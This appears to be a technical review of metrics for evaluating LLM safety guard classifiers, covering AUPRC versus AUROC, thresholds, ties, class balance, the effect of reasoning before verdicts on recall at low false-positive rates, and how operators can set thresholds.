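When two guards have similar AUPRC but very different F1 on the same dataset, the threshold is the likely cause. The gap between a single guard's AUPRC and its F1 has no normal size, because the two metrics measure different things.

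Qwen3Guard-Gen ranks texts best on average, but it flags too many prompts. On ToxicChat, its AUPRC is higher than LLaDA-Guard's (89.8 against 84.5), but its F1 is lower (68.9 against 77.6). Lek and colleagues ran it in strict mode, which counts "controversial" as unsafe. The Qwen Team reports an F1 on ToxicChat about 14 points higher in loose mode, so the choice of mode explains much of the shortfall.

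The ShieldGemma models have the opposite problem, since a threshold of 0.5 is too high for them. On BeaverTails, the 2B and 9B versions have the same AUPRC, 86.8, but F1 scores of 25.2 and 68.8. The 2B version's F1 implies that it caught only about 15% of the unsafe responses. It ranks those responses about as well as the 9B version does but gives most of them scores below 0.5, so a lower threshold would fix much of the problem.

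The 9B version's F1 is also much higher on XSTest responses (86.7) than on SafeRLHF (62.7), where its AUPRC is still 88.4. About half of the SafeRLHF responses are unsafe, so a guard that flagged every response would have an F1 of about 67. A useless guard can therefore have a higher F1 than one that ranks texts well but flags too few.

ShieldGemma 27B also ranks texts poorly. Its AUPRC on XSTest responses is 54.6, compared with 91.2 for the 9B version, and changing the threshold can't improve that. But the cause may be the test set-up rather than the model. For the 27B version on ToxicChat, *ShieldGemma* reports an AUPRC of 81.1 and an "optimal" F1 of 72.9, presumably the highest at any threshold. Lek and colleagues report 63.7 and 30.2. Different thresholds can explain the gap in F1 but not the gap in AUPRC, so the scores or the test texts must also have differed.

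*Granite Guardian* (2024), a report on IBM's guard models of that name, gives a third result for the same ShieldGemma model on ToxicChat, with an AUROC of 0.880 and an F1 of 17.7. In that test, ShieldGemma received only its policy on dangerous content, so a low score for a hateful or sexual prompt could be correct under the policy and still count as a miss.

### Equal AUROC, very different recall at 1% FPR

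AUROC is the average recall over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%. The range from 60% to 61% counts as much as the range from 0 to 1%, even though no operator would accept a guard that flags 60% of safe texts. Consider two guards:

- Guard C scores 60% of unsafe texts above every safe text but can't tell the other 40% from safe ones.
- Guard D scores 60% of safe texts below every unsafe text but can't tell the other 40% from unsafe ones.

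In each case, the guard ranks 60% of the pairs correctly and guesses on the rest, so AUROC is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80. Their other results differ greatly:

| | Guard C | Guard D |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Recall at 1% FPR | 60.4% | 2.5% |
| AUPRC when 50% of texts are unsafe | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| AUPRC when 1% of texts are unsafe | 0.61 | 0.02 |

Guard C suits automatic blocking. Guard D would be almost useless for that, but it could clear 60% of safe texts without missing anything unsafe, which would shorten a review queue.

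In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) argue that safety classifiers often need a false-positive rate (FPR) below 1%, because wrongly blocking 10% of harmless queries would affect millions of users of a large service. They found that having a model reason before it gives a verdict often raises accuracy but lowers recall at 1% FPR.

*Granite Guardian* includes recall at three limits, on a test set that pools several datasets:

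| Guard | AUROC | Recall at 10% FPR | Recall at 1% FPR | Recall at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.0 (8B) | 0.871 | 67.6% | 29.0% | 7.2% |
| Llama Guard 2 (8B) | 0.841 | 66.0% | 23.9% | 3.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 0.826 | 64.8% | 32.0% | 3.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 (2B) | 0.782 | 50.4% | 18.5% | 2.1% |

Llama Guard 3 has a lower AUROC than Granite Guardian 8B and Llama Guard 2, but the highest recall of the four guards at a 1% false-positive rate. All four miss more than two-thirds of unsafe texts at that rate.

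The usual F1 comparison doesn't show that the guards have very different false-positive rates. Granite Guardian 8B has an F1 of 0.758 and Llama Guard 3 has 0.710, but their precision and recall, together with the dataset sizes, imply false-positive rates of roughly 14% and 7%, both far above 1%.

Recall at 1% FPR is very sensitive to labelling errors. Suppose 20 of 1,000 texts labelled safe are in fact unsafe, and a perfect guard scores them like the other unsafe texts. Its AUROC is still 0.99. But flagging every unsafe text would produce 20 apparent false alarms, and the limit is 10. The threshold therefore has to rise until the guard catches only about 50% of the unsafe texts, even though it has made no mistakes. Some of the low figures in the table may partly reflect such labelling errors.

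### Guards that return only a label

A guard that returns only "safe" or "unsafe" has one operating point. Software can still draw a curve by joining that point to two corners, one where the guard flags nothing and one where it flags everything. The area under the resulting lines is

(1 + recall − FPR) / 2

This is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsafe texts that the guard flags and the share of safe texts that it passes. It isn't comparable with an AUROC based on graded scores. A guard with 80% recall and a 5% FPR has a balanced accuracy of 0.875. With graded scores, the same guard could have an AUROC anywhere from 0.76 to 0.99, depending on how it ranked the texts on each side of the threshold.

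Harsh and colleagues list a "ROC-AUC" for each of their 14 guards, and the values match this formula. WildGuard, for example, has a recall of 73.8% and an FPR of 33.2%, for which the formula gives 0.703, the published figure. The formula also reproduces DuoGuard's figure, even though DuoGuard outputs a probability for each category, which could have been used to plot a real ROC curve.

Harsh and colleagues report a balanced accuracy of 0.718 for Granite Guardian, while *Granite Guardian* reports an AUROC of 0.871. Because these are different metrics, the gap doesn't show that the guard did worse in the independent test. The two tests also used different versions of the guard and different datasets.

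### What ties do to the metrics

Scores are most heavily tied when a model outputs only two labels, but graded scores can have many ties too. Saturated probabilities round to exactly 1, and a model that states its confidence as a number tends to repeat a few values.

Suppose a guard gives a score of 100 out of 100 to 60% of unsafe texts and 3% of safe ones. Any threshold flags either all of these texts or none. Flagging them all gives an FPR of 3%, so an operator who needs an FPR of at most 1% must flag nothing, and recall at 1% FPR is zero. Software that draws a straight line between points on the ROC curve would instead report a recall of 20%, which the operator could achieve only by flagging a random third of the tied texts.

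Chegini and colleagues found this problem when they asked QwQ-32B, a general-purpose model, to classify texts and state its confidence from 0 to 100. They compared the stated number with the probability of the verdict token. With reasoning turned off, average recall at 1% FPR was 30.6% for the token probabilities and 10.0% for the stated numbers. The stated numbers gave zero recall on five of the nine datasets, including XSTest responses, where the token probabilities gave 94.9%.

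Yet the two kinds of score ranked texts similarly, with an average rank correlation above 0.8. Chegini and colleagues think the stated confidence takes too few distinct values for a precise threshold. A rank correlation or an AUROC could easily hide this, because each averages over the whole range of scores.

Ties can also inflate AUPRC. Suppose 100 of 1,000 texts are unsafe, and a guard ranks 50 of those highest and gives the other 950 texts the same score. Average precision is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. The trapezoidal rule, which joins the points of the curve with straight lines, gives 0.78. Chu and colleagues used the trapezoidal rule for TWGuard. The two methods usually agree closely when there are few ties, but researchers should report which one they used.

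### How class balance changes AUPRC

AUPRC depends on how common unsafe texts are, because precision does, while AUROC doesn't as long as the texts within each class stay the same. Random scores give an AUPRC roughly equal to the share of texts that are unsafe, so an AUPRC of 0.50 is no better than chance on a balanced dataset but far better than chance when 1% of texts are unsafe.

The original Llama Guard's scores on ToxicChat show how much AUROC and AUPRC can differ. *Granite Guardian* reports an AUROC of 0.955, which seems excellent, while Inan and colleagues report an AUPRC of 0.626. The two teams used different prompts and may have used different subsets, but a gap like this is normal when safe texts far outnumber unsafe ones, and only 12.7% of the prompts are unsafe in the version of ToxicChat that *Granite Guardian* describes. On Inan and colleagues' own test prompts, about 48% of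 which are unsafe, Llama Guard's AUPRC was 0.945. Some of the difference between 0.626 and 0.945 therefore comes from the class balance, so the lower score doesn't by itself show that ToxicChat is harder.

Averaging AUPRC over several datasets, as Lek and colleagues do in their comparison, mixes figures with different chance levels. The average can be used to rank guards tested on the same datasets, but it doesn't predict the AUPRC an operator will see in traffic where perhaps 1% to 5% of messages are unsafe.

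### Datasets with only one class, and pooled datasets

Some test sets, such as SimpleSafetyTests and the HarmBench prompts in *Granite Guardian*, contain only harmful prompts. AUROC is undefined on them, because there are no unsafe–safe pairs to compare. AUPRC is always 1, because every flag is correct. F1 depends only on recall but is higher. In Harsh and colleagues' benchmark, all the BeaverTails texts are harmful. gpt-oss-safeguard caught 36.3% of them, but its F1 is 53.3%.

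Researchers often pool such datasets with others, which can raise or lower AUROC. Suppose a guard scores an unsafe text at 0.9 and a safe one at 0.7 in one dataset, and an unsafe text at 0.5 and a safe one at 0.3 in another. AUROC is 1 in each dataset. In the pooled data, the unsafe text at 0.5 scores below the safe one at 0.7, so AUROC falls to 0.75.

The 2-billion-parameter Granite Guardian shows the same effect. Its AUROC ranges from 0.832 to 0.974 on individual datasets but falls to 0.782 when they are pooled. The pooled figure reflects the fact that the model's scores don't mean the same thing for every kind of text, which an average of the separate AUROCs would hide. This matters to an operator who applies one threshold to mixed traffic.

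Pooling inflates the result when the classes come from different sources. All the safe texts in Harsh and colleagues' benchmark come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of web text, while some of the unsafe ones come from sources where the harm is more obvious. On RealToxicityPrompts alone, Llama Guard 4's balanced accuracy is 0.555, barely better than guessing. Adding the harmful-only sources raises it to 0.612 because recall rises from 22% to 33%. The FPR stays the same, since these sources add no safe texts. In an extreme case, a guard could get a high AUROC just by recognising which dataset each text came from.

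### What guard papers report

Inan and colleagues chose AUPRC for Llama Guard, following Markov and colleagues' work at OpenAI. Their reasons were that it focuses on the unsafe class and that the curve helps operators choose a threshold that balances precision and recall. Later papers have used a wide range of metrics:

| Paper | Ranking metrics | Fixed-threshold metrics | Scores for other guards |
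|---|---|---|---|
| Inan and colleagues | AUPRC | Precision, recall and F1 against GPT-4 and Azure | Highest category probability from each API |
| *ShieldGemma* | AUPRC | Optimal F1, or ordinary F1 for label-only guards | GPT-4's first-token probability; some results copied from other papers |
| *Granite Guardian* | AUROC, AUPRC, recall at 10%, 1% and 0.1% FPR | Precision, recall, F1 | Adapted for each guard |
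| Chegini and colleagues | AUROC, recall at 1%, 3% and 5% FPR | Accuracy, recall, FPR | Label-token probabilities for every model |
| Harsh and colleagues | None (the "ROC-AUC" comes from labels) | Precision, recall, F1, accuracy | None |
| Chu and colleagues | AUPRC, for TWGuard and Llama Guard 3 only | Precision, recall, F1, FPR | First-token probability for Llama Guard 3 |
| Lek and colleagues | AUPRC | F1 at 0.5 | Each guard's official template and recommended settings |

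F1 comparisons between guard models can depend on how each model's threshold is set. *ShieldGemma* reports that the 9B version's F1 is 4.3 points higher than WildGuard's on two public benchmarks. Some of that lead may come from the threshold, because ShieldGemma's F1 uses the best threshold for each dataset, while WildGuard is treated as a label-only guard and scored on its default decisions. WildGuard writes its verdict as tokens, so the ShieldGemma team could have computed graded scores from the token probabilities.

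*Granite Guardian* tests IBM's guards with a general definition of harm, Llama Guard with its full list of categories, and ShieldGemma with a single policy. This is simple to run, but it probably understates ShieldGemma's ability because the test sets also cover harms outside that policy.

In one comparison, Inan and colleagues gave the rival APIs an easier test than they gave Llama Guard. When they measured a single category, they left texts with other kinds of harm out of the APIs' test but kept them as negatives in Llama Guard's. They warned that this could make the APIs' results too optimistic. Even so, on prompts about guns and illegal weapons, OpenAI's API had an AUPRC of only 0.035, compared with 0.798 for Llama Guard and about 0.02 for random scores. The API had no category for weapons at the time, so its low score reflects a different policy and is little evidence of how well it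 detected the harms it was built for.

### What a report should state

A report should first define the score, because the metrics depend on it. It should specify which tokens count and at which position, how probability on other tokens is handled, and how the score combines several categories or a middle label. It should also include the prompt template and the policy, since ShieldGemma's results on ToxicChat show how much they may matter.

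An evaluation should list the number of safe and unsafe texts in each dataset. Readers need the unsafe share to interpret AUPRC, precision and F1, and the number of safe texts to judge a low FPR. The Aegis test set in *Granite Guardian* has 126 safe prompts, so 1% FPR allows one false alarm, and the second-highest-scoring safe prompt effectively sets the threshold. Even the pooled data, with about 6,500 safe texts, allows only six false alarms at 0.1% FPR. The recall figures of 7.2% and 3.3% at that limit could change a lot if a few safe texts were replaced.

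Every figure needs a confidence interval. TWGuard's false-positive rate (FPR) of 0.2% comes from one false alarm among about 532 safe prompts, so the 95% interval runs from almost zero to about 1%. Even with no false alarms, a test needs about 300 safe texts to show with 95% confidence that the FPR is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. For AUROC, AUPRC and recall at a fixed FPR, researchers can resample the test texts many times, recalculate the metric each time and report the range that contains 95% of the results. To compare two guards, they should use the same resampled texts for both and report an interval for the difference.

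A report should include at least one threshold-free metric and one at a stated threshold. AUROC or AUPRC shows whether a better threshold could help, while recall and FPR at the default threshold show what an operator gets without changing anything. If the guard is meant to block texts automatically, the report should also give recall at 1% FPR, preferably with a threshold chosen on separate data. Publishing each text's score and label would let readers calculate any of these metrics at the false-positive rate and class balance that suit their own traffic.

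## What does reasoning before the verdict do to the score?

When a guard reasons first, its verdict-token score depends on the rationale it has just written, which usually already contains the answer. The score is therefore often close to 0 or 1 even when the verdict is wrong. In tests, reasoning has raised accuracy slightly or not at all, but it has usually lowered recall at a 1% false-positive rate (FPR), sometimes by more than half.

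### Why developers train guards to reason

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *GuardReasoner*, expected reasoning to make a guard more accurate, explain its verdicts, and help it recognise harms outside a fixed list of categories. *RSafe* (2025) adds that reasoning should make a guard harder to fool with adversarial prompts.

GuardReasoner's training has two stages. In the first, GPT-4o wrote step-by-step rationales for labelled examples, and Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters learned to write a rationale followed by the labels. The team then sampled several outputs for each example and selected the examples that a model got right only some of the time. The second stage trained the model to prefer its correct outputs on these examples, with more weight on those it failed most often.

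After the first stage, the 1-billion-parameter model had an average F1 of 81.0, compared with 74.7 for the same model trained on labels alone. But the label-only baseline seems weak, which probably explains most of the gain. Its F1 fell as the model grew, to 67.5 at 8 billion parameters, and Na got 81.4 by training the same 1-billion-parameter model on labels alone.

### What the score measures after a rationale

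Without reasoning, the score is p(unsafe | x), where x is the text. With reasoning, it is p(unsafe | x, r), where r is the one rationale that the guard happened to write. The overall probability that a reasoning guard will answer "unsafe" is an average over every rationale it might have written:

p(answers "unsafe" | x) = Σ_r p(r | x) p(unsafe | x, r)

Suppose 70% of a guard's possible rationales conclude that a text is harmful, and the guard then gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.99. The other 30% conclude that the text is harmless, and the probability is then 0.01. The average is about 0.70, which reflects real uncertainty, but an operator who runs the guard once sees either 0.99 or 0.01.

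GuardReasoner's training data contribute to these extremes. GPT-4o wrote the rationales after seeing the correct labels, under instructions to keep its reasoning consistent with the conclusion. The verdict in the training data therefore almost always matches the rationale, and a guard minimizes its loss by giving the matching verdict a probability near 1. That confidence is justified after GPT-4o's rationales but not after the guard's own, which can reach the wrong conclusion.

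Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) call this effect "implicit answer conditioning" in *The Cost of Reasoning*. They studied models that answer questions about images, and found that reasoning tended to make answer-token probabilities worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, even when it improved accuracy. Longer reasoning went with lower confidence on average, so the length of the reasoning was not the cause. A guard's verdict token follows its rationale in the same way, though the models they studied were not guards.

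### Recall at a 1% false-positive rate

The most direct evidence on guards comes from Chegini and colleagues at Apple. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on GuardReasoner's data and tested it with and without reasoning on nine sets of prompts and responses. To get a score without reasoning, they added the start of a JSON answer to the prompt, stopping where the label belongs, and read the probabilities of "Safe" and "Unsafe" there. With reasoning, they let the model finish its rationale first, then added the same text and read the same two probabilities.

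| Fine-tuned Llama-3-8B | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80.6% | 76.9% |
| AUROC | 0.855 | 0.884 |
| Recall at 5% FPR | 46.0% | 62.6% |
| Recall at 3% FPR | 32.2% | 54.8% |
| Recall at 1% FPR | 13.8% | 40.0% |
| Recall at 0.1% FPR | 3.7% | 19.8% |

Reasoning improved accuracy but made every other figure worse. At the default threshold of 0.5, the model with reasoning caught 76.9% of unsafe texts but also flagged 15.3% of safe ones. If the scores of the flagged texts did not help distinguish unsafe texts from safe ones, reducing the false-positive rate (FPR) to 1% would cut recall proportionally, to about 5%. The measured recall at 1% FPR was 13.8%, which is not much better. On XSTest responses, the model with reasoning caught 97.4% of unsafe texts at the default threshold. At 1% FPR it caught none, while the model without reasoning caught 78.2%.

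Extreme scores don't lower recall if the texts stay in the same order, but recall falls when wrong verdicts get scores as extreme as those of correct ones. To see how this happens, Chegini and colleagues cut the rationale off after each token and read the score. In one example from Llama-3-8B before fine-tuning, the unsafe score of a harmless prompt rose from 9% to 99% as the rationale went on.

The average score of all the false positives also climbed towards certainty. Part of this rise occurred because Chegini and colleagues looked only at safe texts that the model ended up flagging. The final scores therefore had to be above 0.5, but that doesn't explain why they ended near 1.

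Training on rationales seems to make the problem worse. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B's recall at 1% FPR was 29.5% with reasoning and 31.8% without. After fine-tuning, it was 13.8% with reasoning and 40.0% without. Chegini and colleagues also tested seven other models without fine-tuning them. For all seven, average recall on the safety datasets was lower with reasoning, by about 2 to 24 points.

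### Does the rationale change the verdict?

Na ran a cleaner test of accuracy by comparing the label-only Llama-3.2-1B with a version trained on the same examples to write a rationale before the label. Average F1 was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without, a negligible difference given that results varied by up to 0.4 between training runs. For the much smaller T5 model, reasoning lowered F1 from 80.02 to 72.97. Na gives this result less weight because T5 may be especially prone to compounding mistakes in a long output.

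Na's result may explain the accuracy gain in the Apple study. Chegini and colleagues appear to have used a single fine-tuned model in both modes, with and without a rationale. That model had been trained to write a rationale before each verdict, so skipping it could have lowered accuracy. When Na trained a separate model for each mode, the gain disappeared.

In *REALGUARD*, Liu and colleagues report a similar comparison at three model sizes. They continued training GuardReasoner's models either with rationales or with labels alone. The models trained with rationales scored 0.5 points higher on F1 at 1 billion parameters, 0.2 lower at 3 billion and 0.7 higher at 8 billion.

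Na argues that hundreds of tokens of reasoning make so little difference because the guard has usually decided before it starts to reason. When Na sampled new rationales for each input, the majority verdict differed from the original on only 5.08% of inputs. Na also trained a linear classifier to detect harm from the guard's hidden state at the verdict, then applied it to earlier states. The classifier's confidence was about 0.67 both near the start of the rationale and at the end.

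Neither result is conclusive. Resampling shows that a guard's rationales usually agree with each other, but they might all correct the same error in the verdict it would have given without reasoning. Average confidence could also stay flat while scores rise for some texts and fall for others.

Reasoning before the verdict can change many verdicts, at least in Llama-3-8B. Chegini and colleagues compared the model's verdicts with and without a rationale. Without one, it wrongly flagged 1,095 safe texts. With one, it cleared 705 of these but wrongly flagged 63 safe texts that it had previously passed.

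Even a 5% chance that the verdict changes between attempts matters to an operator with a 1% limit on false alarms. The same harmless message could pass on one attempt and get a near-certain unsafe score on the next.

### Is the cause the reasoning or the written verdict?

Na also compared LeanGuard, the small encoder with classification heads, with a reasoning guard at 1% FPR. LeanGuard's recall was 44.8% and the reasoning guard's was 10.1%. The two models differ in architecture, pretraining and size as well as in reasoning, so this comparison can't identify the cause. The Apple results fill part of the gap:

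| Model | How it gives its verdict | Recall at 1% FPR | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeanGuard (0.4B) | Classification head | 44.8% | Na |
| Fine-tuned Llama-3-8B | Verdict token, no reasoning | 40.0% | Chegini and colleagues |
| Fine-tuned Llama-3-8B | Verdict token after a rationale | 13.8% | Chegini and colleagues |
| Reasoning guard (1.2B) | Verdict token after a rationale | 10.1% | Na |

A decoder that gives its verdict as a token, without reasoning, performs close to the encoder. This suggests that reasoning causes most of the loss in performance, and that a generative guard that answers directly can rank texts about as well as a classifier when false alarms must be rare. All the models were trained on GuardReasoner's examples, which makes the comparison fairer, but it is still only suggestive because the models differ in size and the two studies used different mixtures of test data.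 Na's label-only version of Llama-3.2-1B would have been a closer comparison, but Na reports only its F1.

### Stated confidence and combined scores

Without reasoning, the confidence that QwQ-32B stated as a number gave much lower recall at 1% FPR than its verdict-token score. Chegini and colleagues also compared the two with reasoning turned on:

| QwQ-32B | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
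|---|---|---|
| Verdict-token score | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Stated confidence | 10.0% | 15.5% |

On average, reasoning made the token score much worse and the stated confidence somewhat better, so the two ended up nearly equal. The token score without reasoning still had the best average. Results varied widely between datasets. With reasoning, stated confidence did far better than the token score on OpenAI's moderation prompts (29.0% against 6.7%), but it had zero recall on four of the nine datasets.

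The wording of the prompt also matters. When the prompt didn't ask for a confidence number, the token score's recall was 31.7% without reasoning and 8.1% with it. Asking for the number roughly doubled the token score's recall after reasoning, even though the score didn't use the number. In another experiment, Chegini and colleagues told QwQ-32B to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain. Its recall with reasoning on ToxicChat rose from 21.5% to 40.1%, though skipping the reasoning still gave better results overall.

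Another remedy is to average the scores produced with and without reasoning. Suppose two texts both score 0.99 after reasoning, but score 0.55 and 0.85 without it. Their averages are 0.77 and 0.92, so a threshold can separate them again. For the five models with published averages on safety data, averaging roughly matched or slightly beat the accuracy of reasoning alone. Its recall at 1% FPR ranged from 3.1 points below to 1.3 points above that of the direct score. Averaging keeps most of the benefits of both modes, but the model has to generate a full rationale for every text.

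Reasoning sometimes improves recall at 1% FPR. The clearest case is QwQ-32B on CovidQA, which tests whether an answer agrees with a reference text. The model's recall was 26.6% without reasoning, 70.6% with it and 79.2% when the two scores were averaged. With reasoning, it wrongly flagged only 2.4% of the correct answers at the default threshold, so the threshold didn't have to rise much to meet the 1% limit. But Lynx-8B, which was trained for this kind of check, did worse with reasoning on the same data (57.4% against 68.8% without).

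There are exceptions in moderation too. On the Aegis test set, K2-Think, another reasoning model, had a recall of 40.9% with reasoning and 28.4% without it. The set has so few safe prompts that the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Agreement between several rationales

An operator can also sample several rationales and use the share of "unsafe" verdicts as the score. This estimates the average over rationales, which a single run leaves out. In the earlier example, where 70% of rationales conclude that the text is harmful, ten samples would typically give a score near 0.7. Welch and colleagues found that agreement with the majority answer over ten samples remained a reliable sign of correctness when their models reasoned, and often became a better one.

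The method may work less well for guards with a strict false-positive limit. Ten samples allow only 11 different scores, so ties could reduce recall to zero, as they do for stated confidence. Na's resampling result suggests that unanimous verdicts are common, including wrong ones. Averaging the ten verdict-token scores would break some of these ties, but either method requires generating ten rationales per text. Welch and colleagues did not test moderation, so the method's effect on a guard's recall at 1% FPR is unknown.

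### Harder policies

Reasoning may help more when a policy departs from ordinary safety rules. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) trained several versions of Llama-3.1-8B on WildGuard's data and tested them on standard benchmarks and custom policies. The table gives average F1. The "Both modes" model learned from examples with and without rationales, so an operator can switch its reasoning on or off.

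| Training and use | Standard benchmarks | Custom policies |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.832 | 0.845 |
| Full rationales, about 300 tokens | 0.841 | 0.878 |
| One-sentence rationales, about 15 tokens | 0.841 | 0.854 |
| Both modes, reasoning off | 0.847 | 0.855 |
| Both modes, reasoning on | 0.846 | 0.868 |

On standard benchmarks, a single sentence of reasoning did as well as a full rationale, and the model trained in both modes did just as well with reasoning off. The rationales may therefore be useful for training even if the guard never writes one once deployed.

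Full rationales did best on custom policies. Nearly all of the gain came from one of the two test sets, CoSA, where F1 rose from 0.818 to 0.882. Its policies can contradict the usual rules, for example by allowing slurs in a game. On the other set, which includes bans on financial and tax advice, F1 rose only from 0.871 to 0.876. Na also expects reasoning to help when rules depend on each other or when the guard has to look something up. Sreedhar and colleagues report only F1, so a guard that reasons about a custom policy could still have poor recall at 1% FPR.

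### Rationales as audit trails

A rationale can also help a person review a verdict, even if it doesn't improve the score. For the GuardReasoner paper, three annotators re-examined texts that the guard had apparently mislabelled, using its explanations as an aid. With the corrected labels, the 8-billion-parameter GuardReasoner's F1 on prompts rose from 81.1 to 89.9, while Llama Guard 3's rose by less than a point.

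This probably overstates GuardReasoner's accuracy, because the annotators reviewed only texts where its labels differed from the original ones. They could also see its arguments, which may have persuaded them to accept its labels.

In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants judged rationales that contained errors. When the model's verdict was wrong and the error was an omission, 35% of responses missed the error and still reported high trust in the model or agreement with it, compared with 14% for contradictions. This is a concern for moderation, where a rationale can sound convincing because it leaves out the detail that makes a request dangerous.

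### Keeping the rationale out of the score

The simplest way to get an explanation without affecting the score is to have the guard write it after the verdict, as ThinkGuard and YuFeng-XGuard do. In Liu and colleagues' tests, these two guards had an F1 about one to two points lower than GuardReasoner's 8-billion-parameter model on both prompts and responses. The guards were trained on different data, so the order of verdict and explanation may not have caused the difference.

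RealGuard reasons before the verdict without writing the reasoning out, an approach called latent reasoning. At each step, the model takes its last hidden state as the next input instead of choosing a word. Training starts from GuardReasoner and replaces the written rationale with hidden states in three stages, first for harmful prompts, then for refusals and finally for harmful responses. In use, the model computes the probability of the end-of-reasoning marker after each step. It stops reasoning when this probability exceeds 0.7, or after six steps, and then writes its labels.

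On average, RealGuard takes 1.6 to 3.3 steps, depending on its size, whereas GuardReasoner writes more than 260 tokens of reasoning. The 8-billion-parameter RealGuard has an average F1 of 84.9, compared with 84.0 for GuardReasoner. RealGuard also scored 0.7 to 2.1 points higher than the versions that Liu and colleagues continued to train with rationales or with labels alone.

With latent reasoning, the score no longer depends on which rationale the guard samples, because the same text always produces the same hidden states. But the hidden states could still commit the guard to an answer too early. Liu and colleagues report F1, accuracy and recall at the default threshold, but not AUROC, calibration error or recall at 1% FPR, so it isn't clear whether RealGuard avoids the overconfidence of written reasoning.

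For audits, a separate 1-billion-parameter model writes an explanation based on the text and RealGuard's hidden states. A language model judged 86% to 88% of these explanations acceptable. The figure was 84% when the explaining model saw only the text, so the guard's own reasoning contributes little to making the explanations acceptable. In one case, RealGuard allowed a chatbot's false claim that the heart drug digoxin can't be fatal, and the explaining model defended the claim as factual.

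*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) introduces LR-Guard, which avoids even these few sequential steps. It learns from a teacher model that writes out the most plausible harmless reading of a prompt, then the most plausible harmful one, and then compares them. LR-Guard replaces this text with 32 special tokens at the end of its input and processes them all in one pass. When Islam and colleagues trained and tested both models on the same dataset, LR-Guard's F1 was 88.0 on Aegis 2.0 (87.2 for the teacher), 88.9 on WildGuard's data (89.1) and 83.7 on ToxicChat (82.3).

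LR-Guard's scores could still be overconfident. It is trained partly to reproduce the label probabilities that the teacher calculates after writing its reasoning, so its scores may be extreme like the teacher's. It also writes "safe" or "unsafe" twice, first as the winner of the comparison and then as the final label. The score is more useful when read at the winner, because by the final label the answer is already in the text.

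## How should a threshold be set, and when should a second check decide?

An operator with calibrated scores can calculate a threshold from how harmful a false alarm is compared with a missed violation. If the scores only rank messages well, the operator can pick the threshold that keeps false alarms within a set limit on a sample of its own safe traffic. Both methods usually give a threshold other than 0.5, the common default. Sending some messages to a larger guard or a person for a second check can reduce errors further, but only if the first guard's scores identify the messages it is likely to get wrong.

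### A threshold from costs

Let p be the calibrated probability that a message is unsafe. Flagging the message has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FA, where C_FA is the cost of a false alarm. Letting it pass has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Flagging is cheaper when

p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.10. If a false alarm is three times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 0.75. Operators rarely know what either error costs in money, but they need only the ratio, which they can estimate by asking how many harmless messages they would block to stop one harmful one.

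The rule needs probabilities that are accurate on the operator's own traffic, and a developer's description of a score as calibrated doesn't guarantee that. Mistral calls Shieldstral's score calibrated and recommends it for thresholding or ranking. But in the test on Bluesky posts described earlier, only 7% of the posts that Shieldstral flagged at a threshold of 0.5 were unsafe. If the score had been calibrated for those posts, at least half of the flagged ones would have been unsafe.

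### A threshold from a false-alarm budget

The second method needs only a good ranking:

1. Collect a random sample of recent safe messages that played no part in training the guard.
2. Score them and sort the scores from highest to lowest.
3. Choose the lowest threshold that flags no more of them than the budget allows.
4. Check the false-positive rate (FPR) on a second safe sample, and measure recall on a set of unsafe messages.

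If the guard may flag at most 1% of safe messages, it can flag 50 in a sample of 5,000. If the 50th highest score is 0.84 and the 51st is 0.83, the threshold is 0.84. A second sample is needed to check this threshold because it partly fits the quirks of the first.

Both methods flag every text that scores above a single cut-off. Lek and colleagues cite the Neyman–Pearson lemma as a theoretical reason for this. Under the lemma, no other rule could achieve higher recall at the same FPR if the score were the true likelihood ratio between unsafe and safe texts, but real guards only approximate that ratio.

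To estimate the false positive rate (FPR) from a random sample of messages, reviewers need to label only those the guard flags. Suppose it flags 189 of 10,000 messages, and reviewers find that 99 of the 189 are safe. If about 1% of traffic is unsafe, the FPR is 99/9,900, or 1%. The exact share of unsafe messages hardly affects this result as long as they are rare. Recall is much harder to measure, because the misses are scattered among the 9,811 messages that the guard passed.

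An operator can also skip labelling and limit the share of all traffic that the guard flags. This share overstates the false alarms, since some flags are correct. In the example above, the guard flags 1.89% of messages, but only 0.99% of messages are false alarms. At Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, set thresholds so that their classifiers would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. In production, two of the systems refused 0.073% and 0.038% of queries. The public data therefore gave roughly the right level, though the second system's rate was less than half the target.

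### Precision when unsafe messages are rare

A low FPR can still produce mostly false alarms. Precision depends on recall R, the false-positive rate F and the unsafe share of traffic π:

precision = πR / [πR + (1 − π)F]

For a guard with 90% recall at 1% FPR, 100,000 messages would give these results:

| Unsafe share | Unsafe messages caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,000 | 900 | 91% |
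| 1% | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 999 | 8% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes from row to row, while the number of correct flags falls tenfold. When 0.1% of traffic is unsafe, the guard would need an FPR of about 0.09% at the same recall to reach 50% precision.

Recall of 90% is also optimistic. The best guard in the earlier comparison of reasoning and direct verdicts had 45% recall at 1% FPR. With those rates, precision is 31% when 1% of traffic is unsafe.

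The false-positive budget should start from the number of false alarms reviewers have time to check, not a round percentage. If a service handles a million safe messages a day and its reviewers can check 500 false alarms, it needs a false positive rate (FPR) of at most 0.05%.

### Why 0.5 is a poor default

A threshold of 0.5 is convenient because it reproduces the verdict a two-label guard would generate. Under the cost rule, it is correct only if the scores are calibrated and both kinds of mistake are equally harmful.

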